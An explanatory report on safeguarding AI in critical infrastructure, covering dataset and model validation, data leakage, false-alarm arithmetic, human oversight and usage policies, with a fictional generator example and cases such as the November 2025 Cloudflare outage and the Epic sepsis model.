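# AI in critical infrastructure: validating data and models, human oversight, and usage policies

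## The three safeguards and the systems they protect

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. US federal policy recognises 16 sectors, which cover familiar examples such as electricity, water, transport and hospitals, as well as dams, banks, farms, chemical plants and government buildings.

Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A controller that opens a valve is OT, while the payroll system in the same company's head office is ordinary information technology (IT). The difference matters for AI because a mistake in OT can have direct physical effects. For example, a wrong pressure setting can burst a water main.

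Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge that the United States is adopting AI in these systems faster than it can guard against the risks. Their paper, *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on December 3, 2026, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they have struggled with ever since. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

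Most of the protections experts recommend are ordinary engineering and cybersecurity measures, but three are specific to AI. Operators can validate the data and the model by checking that the data are correct, representative, traceable and in the expected form, and by testing whether the model performs well enough for its intended use. They can have people monitor the automated process. They can also adopt an AI usage policy that specifies which AI systems staff may use, for what purposes, with which data and with whose approval.

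### What AI does at each layer of a plant

Engineers often picture an industrial site as a stack of layers, known as the Purdue Model, with the physical process at the bottom and the business at the top. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. It includes a table of established and potential uses of AI by layer, condensed below.

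| Layer | What sits there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | The devices supply the data that models learn from and that reveal large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process automatically | Lightweight pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
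| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that track the whole site, and "historians", which store its past readings | Models predict maintenance needs and offer recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents improve workflows, while other models search plant and office data for threats |

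The AI in layers 0 to 3 is typically predictive machine learning, which learns from past readings to classify or forecast new ones. Large language models, which produce text in answer to a prompt, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software or equipment, are typically used in layers 4 and 5. The language models sometimes work on data exported from the plant.

Data mostly travel up this stack and commands travel down, so an error's consequences depend on where it occurs. A badly calibrated sensor at layer 0 can cause errors in every model above it. A bad model at layer 1 can send commands to the equipment with no screen or operator in between.

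### The generator example

CISA and its partners illustrate their advice with a fictional organisation deciding whether to use AI for predictive maintenance of an industrial generator. Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when data suggest it is about to fail, instead of at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. The example is simple enough to use for each safeguard.

Generator failures cause the organisation long downtime and high maintenance costs, so it wants a system that detects potential failures 30 days in advance. The system needs the generator's past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it must process large volumes of new data in near-real time. The organisation also requires that the collected data be protected and any access or changes logged, and that data collection not push the network past 80% of its bandwidth. False alarms must be rare and carry enough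 context for an operator to act on them. The organisation will consider the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness, an index of how productively a machine runs, improves by 10%.

This is incomplete as a specification. The only risk it mentions is that the organisation might replace equipment too early, which would be the result of a false alarm. It does not mention the opposite error, in which the model gives no warning and the generator breaks down, even though the system is meant to prevent breakdowns. Missed failures would show up only in the downtime figure, mixed with every other cause of downtime. The description also gives no number for "rare". An operator would have to settle both points before validating the model.

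### Informing, recommending and acting

How much harm a model can do depends on how its output is used. CISA distinguishes more passive AI systems from active ones that directly influence control. The passive group is worth splitting again into systems that give a person information and systems that give advice, because the person has a different job in each case.

An AI system that informs produces a forecast, a score or an alarm, and a person decides what to do about it. It can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. In the generator case, the model might report a worn bearing as healthy, and the technicians who used to inspect it by hand may have stopped. False alarms do harm more slowly. CISA warns that they distract operators and add to their mental load, which can lead to further human error as well as needless downtime. Language models can also invent plausible answers.

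A system that recommends also proposes an action, such as replacing the bearing within the month. A wrong recommendation causes harm only if a person accepts it, but this protects the plant only if that person has independent grounds for disagreeing. CISA suggests training staff to check the output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses. It also suggests passing recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. If nobody checks a mistaken recommendation to replace the bearing, the organisation takes a working generator out of service and scraps a good part. A missing recommendation is harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to question.

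When AI acts, it changes a setting or the control logic by itself. If the generator model could shut the machine down, a false alarm would take power offline, and other machines would have to pick up the load. Such problems can grow before operators notice them, and CISA warns that unreliable AI could raise the risk of cascading failure, in which one fault sets off the next. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggle with cascades and crises that go beyond the assumptions of their training. They conclude that such systems need limits on their autonomy. CISA likewise advises operators to limit active control by AI unless there is a human in the loop, meaning that the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not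 be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

The boundaries between these roles can shift without any change to the model. A recommending system becomes an acting one if staff approve every recommendation out of habit, or if someone connects the model's output to the system that issues work orders.

### Where the safeguards come from

The three safeguards entered US policy as a group through a series of federal risk assessments. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required the nine federal agencies responsible for the infrastructure sectors to assess the risks of AI in each sector within 90 days. By January 2024, they had submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure. CISA reviewed the assessments, and DHS used the results in guidelines it published for operators in April 2024.

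In an appendix to *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, summarises the measures the agencies had proposed for managing risk. Some were established practices, such as supply-chain risk management, incident planning and staff training. The strategies more specific to AI were "dataset and model validation, human monitoring of automated processes, and AI use policies". The summary does not indicate that anyone had tested these measures and compared the results.

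In the same assessments, the agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. The largest categories were operational awareness and performance optimisation, with 22 uses each, followed by the automation of operations with 21 and event detection with 19. The agencies reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly to support functions that were already partly automated, and they saw its use in more complex functions as a future development. Less than three years later, Pendleton and colleagues describe sectors that increasingly rely on AI for their core operations.

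GAO then checked the 17 assessments against six activities that it considers basic to any assessment of AI risk. All 17 identified uses of AI, 15 fully documented their method, and 16 fully identified mitigation strategies. But none evaluated the level of risk, which requires both the probability of an event and the size of the harm, and only one gave any likelihood. Seven partly mapped their mitigations to the risks they were meant to reduce, and the other ten did not map them at all. One assessment, for example, referred to multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without stating what they were.

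A little arithmetic shows why this leaves the benefit of the safeguards unmeasured. In the simplest version, the level of a risk is the probability *p* of an event in a year multiplied by the cost *C* if it happens. The yearly benefit of a safeguard is then the fall in that product:

benefit = (*p* × *C* without the safeguard) − (*p* × *C* with it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed generator failure costs $2 million and that better validation of the model would halve the chance of one. If that chance is one in ten each year, validation cuts the expected annual loss from $200,000 to $100,000, so it is worth $100,000 a year. If the chance is one in a thousand, validation is worth only $1,000 a year. The two cases look the same in an assessment that leaves out the probability. Without the mapping, it is also unclear which term a safeguard is supposed to change. Validation should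 make a wrong output less likely. Human monitoring should stop some wrong outputs from taking effect and may limit the damage from the rest. A usage policy affects whether staff put an unsuitable system into service at all.

GAO assessed documents, so its findings don't count against the safeguards themselves. A measure can work well in a plant even if the federal agency overseeing the plant never estimated the measure's value. The agencies attributed the gaps to the short deadline and a lack of data on uses and risks. DHS also had not asked for likelihoods, risk levels or a mapping in the template it gave them. GAO recommended that DHS fix its guidance quickly, and DHS agreed, with a target of March 31, 2025. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and DHS had moved its estimate to March 31, 2027, citing a federal review of infrastructure policy.

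### What is voluntary and what is binding

The AI-specific guidance described so far is voluntary for American operators. CISA states in a disclaimer that the OT principles impose no requirements and do not override existing legal duties. The agencies add that current international technical standards for AI are broadly aligned with IT settings, so operators will find few written for plants.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to fill part of that gap. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of April 7, announced plans for a version of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for infrastructure operators and invited contributions. The profile would cover rigorous testing, predictable behaviour, and systems that degrade gracefully or fail safe, and would help operators tell their suppliers what they require.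 The note's examples include systems that act, such as AI agents that respond to cyber incidents by themselves within tested guardrails. As of June 2026, the project's page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, had the concept note and a mailing list but no draft.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for infrastructure do not apply yet. It treats certain AI systems as high-risk and sets duties on data, accuracy, monitoring, human oversight and the conduct of the organisations that deploy them. A system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I covers AI built into products that EU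 law already regulates.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both routes and gave them different dates. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III uses, such as AI safety components in power grids or waterworks, apply from December 2, 2027, and those for Annex I products apply from August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for showing companies how to comply were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

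In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the amendment removed machines and their AI safety components from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate Machinery Regulation. They give the example of a forklift whose AI-assisted emergency brake fails to recognise a person.

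The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", on which the infrastructure category depends. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify. The generator system would probably not qualify, even at a public power station, because its stated aims are to reduce downtime and cost. If the vendor sold the same model as a way to prevent dangerous failures, it could count as a safety component and be subject to the full set of duties.

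## Checking the data a model learns from and runs on

Dataset validation starts before anyone builds a model and continues for as long as the model runs, because a model trained on good data will still give bad answers if a sensor later starts sending it faulty readings. In the generator example, the organisation has two kinds of data, sensor readings and maintenance records, which can be wrong in different ways.

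### Recording where the data came from

An engineer should be able to trace every reading to the instrument that produced it, and every later change to the person who made it. This history is called the data's provenance. For the generator, it would include each sensor's location, unit, sampling rate and last calibration, along with any data cleaning before training. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, warns that data without such information are hard to interpret and can lead to faulty models.

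The same guidance uses provenance as a defence against tampering. The organisation can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from a file, when it collects the data and again before using it. Changing even one reading changes the hash, so a mismatch shows that the data has changed. An attacker who can rewrite the data might also be able to rewrite the stored hash, so NSA and its partners also recommend digital signatures, which tie each revision to the person who made it, and a ledger in which entries can be added but not altered. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

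These measures protect data only after it is signed. If a loose vibration sensor reports half the true value, the wrong figure still gets a valid hash and signature.

Data from outside the organisation carry a further risk, because some large public datasets are partly lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address on the list can change what later users download. According to the NSA guidance, poisoning a dataset this way costs about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A generator model that learns only from the plant's own readings avoids this attack, but a language model that helps staff search the manuals may have learned from such data. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. The cost figures do not measure how many attacks on operators the recommended controls have stopped.

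### Checking sensors, clocks and gaps

The next step is to check whether the readings mean what they appear to mean. CISA notes that good, consistent sensor data can be hard to collect in plants spread over many sites, and that older equipment often lacks standard data formats. People who know the equipment therefore have to do much of the checking.

An unnoticed change of units can cause large errors. NSA and its partners give the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres without the model's training data reflecting the change. At the generator, a replacement sensor might report bearing temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. An upper limit of 120 would catch the error for a bearing at 80°C, which would read 176, but not for one at 45°C, which would read 113. Comparing the new sensor with a second thermometer would reveal the error in both cases.

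The clocks on different systems need to agree because the model has to learn what happens before a failure. If the vibration logger records in local time and the maintenance system records in universal time, readings from after a breakdown can appear to come from before it. An engineer can test for this by finding an event that both systems must have recorded, such as an emergency stop, and comparing the two timestamps.

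Engineers need to know why data are missing before they fill the gaps. Some plant historians, the databases that log sensor readings, store a value only when it changes, so an hour with no data could mean that the reading held steady or that the sensor failed. Gaps can also mislead a model. If technicians unplug the logger whenever they open the generator, the model may learn that missing data predict a repair.

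### Checking labels against maintenance records

The generator model also needs the right answer, or label, for each hour of past data, which is "yes" if the machine failed within the next 30 days and "no" otherwise. These labels have to come from maintenance records, which people wrote mostly for other purposes, such as ordering parts and paying contractors.

Suppose the generator fails on June 1 and a clerk enters the repair on June 11. If the engineers use the date of entry, the warning period runs from May 12 to June 11 instead of from May 2 to June 1. The ten days of early symptoms before May 12 are then labeled "no", and the ten days after June 1, when the machine stood broken, are labeled "yes". The model could learn that a stationary generator is about to fail. The sensor data show when the shaft stopped turning, so engineers can use them to find the correct date. With only a few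 failures, an engineer can check each one by hand.

Preventive replacements are harder to label because when a technician replaces a bearing that still works, nobody finds out whether it would have failed within the month. The organisation can inspect the old bearing for damage or leave the period out of the training data. The problem grows once the model is in service, because its recommendations influence which bearings technicians replace early and therefore which failures the next version can learn from.

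### Looking for rare and dangerous conditions

A plant can have many readings but very few failures. Suppose the organisation has hourly readings for ten years, during which the generator failed six times. Of the 87,600 readings, 6 × 30 × 24 = 4,320 fall in the month before a failure. But the 720 readings before any one failure all describe the same deteriorating part, so the model really has only six examples to learn from.

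The imbalance also makes accuracy a poor measure of performance. A model that always answered "no" would be right about 95% of the time and would miss every failure. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to using accuracy to evaluate fault detection in bearings. In the paper's experiments, the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive for how well a model handled new ones. More hours of data from the same six failures would help much less than data from a seventh.

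To test whether the data are representative, the organisation can list the conditions it most fears and count the examples of each. It might find four bearing failures, one winding failure, one cooling failure and no examples from start-up. Those data can't support any claim about start-up failures, however well the model scores overall. CISA lists capturing safety-related edge cases as a particular difficulty in industrial settings. The organisation could borrow records from similar generators, damage parts deliberately on a test rig or simulate the missing faults, though CISA also warns operators against depending on synthetic data. A more modest option is to use the model only for bearing failures and keep the existing inspections for everything else.

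Routine data cleaning can worsen the shortage of failure examples. To defend against poisoned data, NSA and its partners recommend algorithms that find and remove statistically unusual points before training. In failure prediction, those points may be the failures, so a person who knows the machine should review the points the algorithm flags before it deletes them.

### Keeping training and test data apart

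Engineers normally hold back part of the data to test the finished model. Data leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable at the time of a real prediction is used to develop the model. The test score is then too high, and the operator discovers this only once the model is in use.

Time series make this mistake easy. Suppose a bearing's vibration rises over several days before it fails, and the engineers cut the record into overlapping three-day windows. They then assign the windows to training or testing at random:

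| Window | Vibration (mm/s) | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Days 4–6 | 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 | Training |
| Days 5–7 | 2.6, 3.1, 3.7 | Testing |
| Days 6–8 | 3.1, 3.7, 4.4 | Training |

All three windows precede the same failure, so they have the same label. Every reading in the test window also appears in the training data, so the model can get the answer right just by recognising readings from the neighbouring windows. It will not be able to do this for the next real failure, which will involve a new bearing. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes this form of leakage, in which engineers cut the sequences before splitting the data, as particularly underexamined.

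The remedy is to split the record by date before cutting it into windows, and to keep all the readings from one failure on the same side of the split. A 30-day forecast also needs a gap before the boundary. If the test period begins on June 1, the label for May 20 depends on whether the generator fails by June 19, so it contains information from the test period. Leaving the last 30 days before the boundary out of the training data removes this overlap.

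Leakage can also come through a single column. The maintenance system might have a field for "replacement bearing ordered", which someone fills in after a technician hears a grinding noise. A model with access to that field would appear to predict failures very well, but it would only be detecting problems that a technician had already noticed. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends setting the time of each prediction and removing every variable that would not be available at that time. It also lists implausibly high performance from one or a few variables as a warning sign.

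### How common leakage is and how much it matters

The best-known survey of leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), covers scientific research and found the problem in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Many entries come from medicine and biology, but a few are closer to infrastructure, including a review of IT operations in which three of nine papers had leaked information from the future. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four papers on predicting civil wars, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

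These totals come from reviews aimed at finding errors, so they don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole. They also count leaks without measuring their effects, which more recent work has tried to do for each kind of leak. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) pairs each leaking test with a clean one on the same data split, so that any difference in results comes from the leak. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 benchmark datasets, using the test data to choose between models or settings raised the AUC by only 0.013 to 0.045. AUC is a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

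The effect can be far larger in the generator's own field. Vieira and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the accuracy of bearing-fault models fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when researchers stopped putting the same bearings in both the training and test data. They also cite a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024, only six of which split their data rigorously. Moving some bearings to the test set also leaves fewer to learn from, which could itself lower accuracy. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. Performance still dropped on unfamiliar bearings, which they attribute to leakage. Their data come from test benches, so the exact numbers may not hold in a power station, but a model used there will also encounter unfamiliar bearings when old ones are replaced.

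Operators who buy a ready-made forecasting model may be unable to keep test data out of its training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a comparison on a Spanish energy dataset that was in the training data of the general-purpose models under test. One of them, Chronos, had an error of 4.854 on a percentage scale, against 8.102 for the best conventional model. The result doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain on new data.

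An operator can at least ask the vendor which machines, failures and dates were in the test set and how they differed from those in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan offer researchers a template for this kind of argument, and *REFORMS* (2024) provides broader reporting standards. All of this work detects inflated scores, but it prevents a breakdown only if the corrected score leads someone to reject the model, improve it or limit its use. These studies do not track whether that happens.

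### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes several of these checks legal duties for high-risk systems, although the duties for infrastructure safety components do not apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online text that includes the 2026 amendment, requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and conditions in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. A supplier that trained a safety system on generators in a mild climate would have to consider whether the data suited a power station in a desert.

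The article requires data-management practices that cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions about what the data measure, and any gaps that prevent compliance. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect people's health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, replacing bearings early on a model's advice affects the data the model later receives.

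Article 10 sets no minimum number of failures or acceptable error rate, so two suppliers could disagree about what is "sufficiently representative". It covers the data used to develop a system and does not mention checks on each live input. If the system involves no model training, the requirements apply only to the test data.

### Checking each live input

Once the model is in service, software should check each new batch of data before the model uses it. The usual tool is a schema, a description of what valid input looks like. One for the generator might include these checks, with invented limits:

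| Check | Expected input | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 12 named columns, each appearing once | An update that exports a column twice |
| Range | Bearing temperature between 0 and 120°C | A reading of 176 from a Fahrenheit sensor |
| Time | Each timestamp later than the last | A clock that jumps backwards |
| Count | 24 rows per day | Missing hours |
| Size | Less than 1 MB per file | An export that repeats old data |

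A frozen sensor that reports 65°C for a week would pass all these checks. Catching it requires a rule about how readings change over time.

Schema checks entered machine-learning practice largely through Google. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argued that input errors can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy, so data deserve as much care as the algorithm. According to *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), the Google system compared each record with a list of data types and loose limits, such as a rule that an age can't be negative, and could also measure whether a variable's distribution had shifted. The Google team identified bugs in code as a common source of bad data.

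Shankar and colleagues studied the same problem at Meta, where such checks were already in place, and concluded that schema validation was "necessary but not sufficient". Meta's systems retrain models every few hours or days and test each new version on a held-back portion of the latest data. A bug that corrupts the latest data probably corrupts the held-back portion too, so the damaged model passes its test.

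Meta's engineers at first received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for a variable dropped by more than 30%, but there were so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. The replacement summarises each day's data and compares it with many earlier days, to avoid flagging ordinary differences between, for example, a Sunday and a Monday. It also groups related variables to avoid treating each as a separate problem. In a case study on Instagram data, the new method raised precision, the share of alerts that pointed to real corruption, by an average factor of 2.1 over the baseline.

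That is evidence of better detection. The study defines corruption by whether a model's performance drops after retraining, which makes the alerts relevant, but it doesn't count the failures engineers avoided by acting on them. Meta's difficulty also came partly from scale, since its datasets can have tens of thousands of variables, while an operator with a dozen sensors can write sensible limits for each by hand. The lesson about false alarms is probably more applicable to plants, because their operators can silence warnings too.

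### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, had an outage after a live input went unchecked. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to an input file for a machine-learning model that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The file lists the features, or individual traits, the model uses.

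At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of underlying tables they already had access to. A query to that database generated a new feature file every five minutes. The query requested the columns of a table by name without specifying the database, so after the change it returned duplicates from the underlying tables along with the original columns. Checking the type and range of each row might not have caught the fault, which was in the file's repeated names and total length.

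The software that routes traffic did have a limit. To reserve memory in advance, it allowed 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The new file exceeded 200, and the code had no way of handling the resulting error except to crash. (Going from 60 to more than 200 is more than a tripling, while Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, so the published figures leave some of the growth unexplained.)

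The failure spread quickly because Cloudflare sent each new version of the file to its whole network within minutes to keep up with bots' changing tactics. The permissions change had reached only part of the database cluster, so each run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network alternately recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and restored an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble started, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

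Sites stayed up for customers on an older version of the traffic software, but every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. In a power or water plant, this could be more dangerous than a crash, because the system would keep producing wrong answers with no outage to alert anyone.

In a May 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare described what it had changed. Most configuration changes, including files like this one, now go out in stages, while software monitors the network's health and reverses the change if something goes wrong. If the bot detector can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, traffic continues without the detector. A new internal rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state before processing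 anything.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both the November outage and another on December 5, 2025. This is plausible because the company knows exactly how the failure happened, and several of the changes would interrupt that process. But it is the company's own judgement about a past event, and a log of bad files the new system had rejected in live use would be stronger evidence.

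Operators would also need to adapt the remedy of keeping the last good file. It works for a list of features, which changes slowly, but it would be dangerous for the generator's vibration readings, because a model that kept receiving last week's values would classify a failing bearing as healthy. When live readings fail their checks, the software should withhold the prediction and notify the operator that it has done so.

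## Testing a model before it goes into service

Checking the data makes a model's test score more believable, but the organisation still has to decide whether the score is good enough and whether the model will perform as well at the plant. The generator model has to warn of failures 30 days ahead without raising so many false alarms that technicians stop responding.

### Detection, false alarms and precision

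A model like this usually produces a risk score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms.

Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of faults that trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that trigger one. Precision is the share of alarms caused by actual faults. It depends on both the model and the base rate, which is how often faults occur.

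Suppose a company runs a fleet of generators and a fault develops in 1% of machine-months, where a machine-month is one machine running for one month. The model detects 90% of the faults and has a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 machine-months, the results would be:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

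Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, which is about 15%. With sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

A perfect detection rate would raise precision to only 17%, because the 9,900 healthy months would still produce just as many false alarms. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

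The specification for the generator requires false alarms to be "rare", which is ambiguous. A vendor could say this model meets the requirement because 95% of healthy months pass without an alarm, even though technicians find nothing wrong on 85% of call-outs. CISA advises operators to know how many false positives to expect and how they compare with the base rate of true positives.

Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm leads to a $2,000 inspection and a missed failure costs $2 million (both invented figures), 585 inspections cost $1.17 million and could prevent up to $180 million in losses. The same model would be a bad choice for shutting generators down automatically, because it would shut them down 495 times without cause.

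### From held-out data to a limited release

The developer normally starts by testing the model on data held back from training. This test takes little effort and, if there is no leakage, shows whether the model learned anything beyond its training examples. But the held-back readings often come from the same machines and years as the training data, so a model that has learned the quirks of those machines can still score well.

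A test on a later period is harder because the plant may have replaced parts or changed how it runs the generator. For example, the developer might train the model on data up to the end of 2023 and test it on 2024 and 2025. The operator should choose the cut-off date because it knows when those changes happened. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 20 methods on five datasets in time order. A simple model that had learned from labelled past incidents did as well as or better than more complex ones. Its main version reads each stretch of data forwards and backwards, which is fine for reviewing an incident afterwards but impossible for a live alarm, so they also tested a version that reads only forwards.

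External validation tests a model on data from a site, period or population not used to build it. For example, another power station may mount its vibration sensors in a different place or run its generators at a different load. If the model scores much worse there, it probably depended on something specific to the first site. The buyer or an independent evaluator should run this test, and the most useful place to run it is the site where the model will be used.

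More records can't show what would have happened if the model had been in control. For example, if the model would have reduced a generator's load on June 1 but the operators did not, the records don't show how the generator would have responded. Engineers can simulate that action, as well as conditions missing from the records, such as a failure during start-up. The plant's own engineers should check the simulator against incidents they understand, because it reproduces only the physics that someone put into it.

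In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the model to a real controller while a computer simulates the machine. They might find that the model takes two seconds to produce an output when the controller needs one within a tenth of a second, or that the controller behaves dangerously when the connection drops. A pure simulation could miss both problems. The plant's control engineers should run this stage with the equipment supplier.

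CISA recommends a similar order for industrial plants. Operators start with quick, simplified tests on dedicated test equipment, move on to more realistic systems that include hardware in the loop, and only then test the AI further in production. Software copies of controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. CISA also suggests asking vendors what their tests depended on, such as a particular operating system version.

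In shadow mode, the operator runs the model on live data and records its outputs without acting on them. This shows how many alarms the model would raise in an ordinary week and whether its inputs arrive on time. With 100 generators and the rates above, six months in shadow mode would produce about 30 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. The same period would include only about six real faults, so the detection rate would still be very uncertain. A plant with a single generator would wait more than eight years, on average, for one fault.

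Shadow mode can't show how technicians will respond to the model's outputs, because nobody acts on them. Technicians may ignore the alarms, or they may trust the model so much that they skip inspections. To find out, the operator needs a limited release, in which technicians use the model on a few machines and keep the old arrangement for the rest. The operator can also compare downtime between the two groups of machines, which is the first direct test of whether the model helps. Existing inspections should continue during the trial, and someone at the plant needs the authority to stop it.

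### Testing with data the vendor has not seen

A vendor can overfit to a test without cheating. Suppose the test set has ten failures and a worthless model has an even chance of catching each one. The probability that it catches eight or more is about 5%. If the vendor tries 20 such models and keeps the best, the probability that the best one catches eight or more is about two in three, assuming the models' errors are independent. In service, that model would probably catch only about half the failures.

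The buyer can avoid this by setting aside the records of certain machines before sharing any data with bidders, then running each bidder's finished model on those records once. If a vendor revises its model after seeing the result, the next test needs fresh data. An operator with only six recorded failures can't hold back many, so utilities with similar equipment may need to pool their records or pay an independent laboratory to keep a shared test set.

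The White House budget office similarly advises federal agencies to test AI products before awarding a contract and to use data the vendor cannot access for independent evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* (2026). Its guidance covers federal purchases, so a private utility would have to write the same condition into its own contracts.

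The buyer should also run its existing method on the hidden data. A model that catches 90% of generator failures is a poor purchase if a simple vibration limit already catches 88%. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost, according to Biometric Update's description of a GAO review of 13 federal AI purchases.

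### The Epic sepsis model

External validation can reveal that a model performs worse than its supplier reported, as happened with a model used in hospitals to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

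*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the sepsis model's AUC in external validations. At the bottom of that range, the model did slightly worse than chance.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for the poor performance. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this predictor resembles the "replacement bearing ordered" field in the generator's maintenance records.

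Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the original used fixed coefficients, while the new one trains on local data. Wong and Currey's team tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using predictions it had made in live service. The original kept running silently, so the team could compare both versions on the same patients.

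They set the threshold at each site so that the new model would detect 60% of cases:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Score needed for an alert | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

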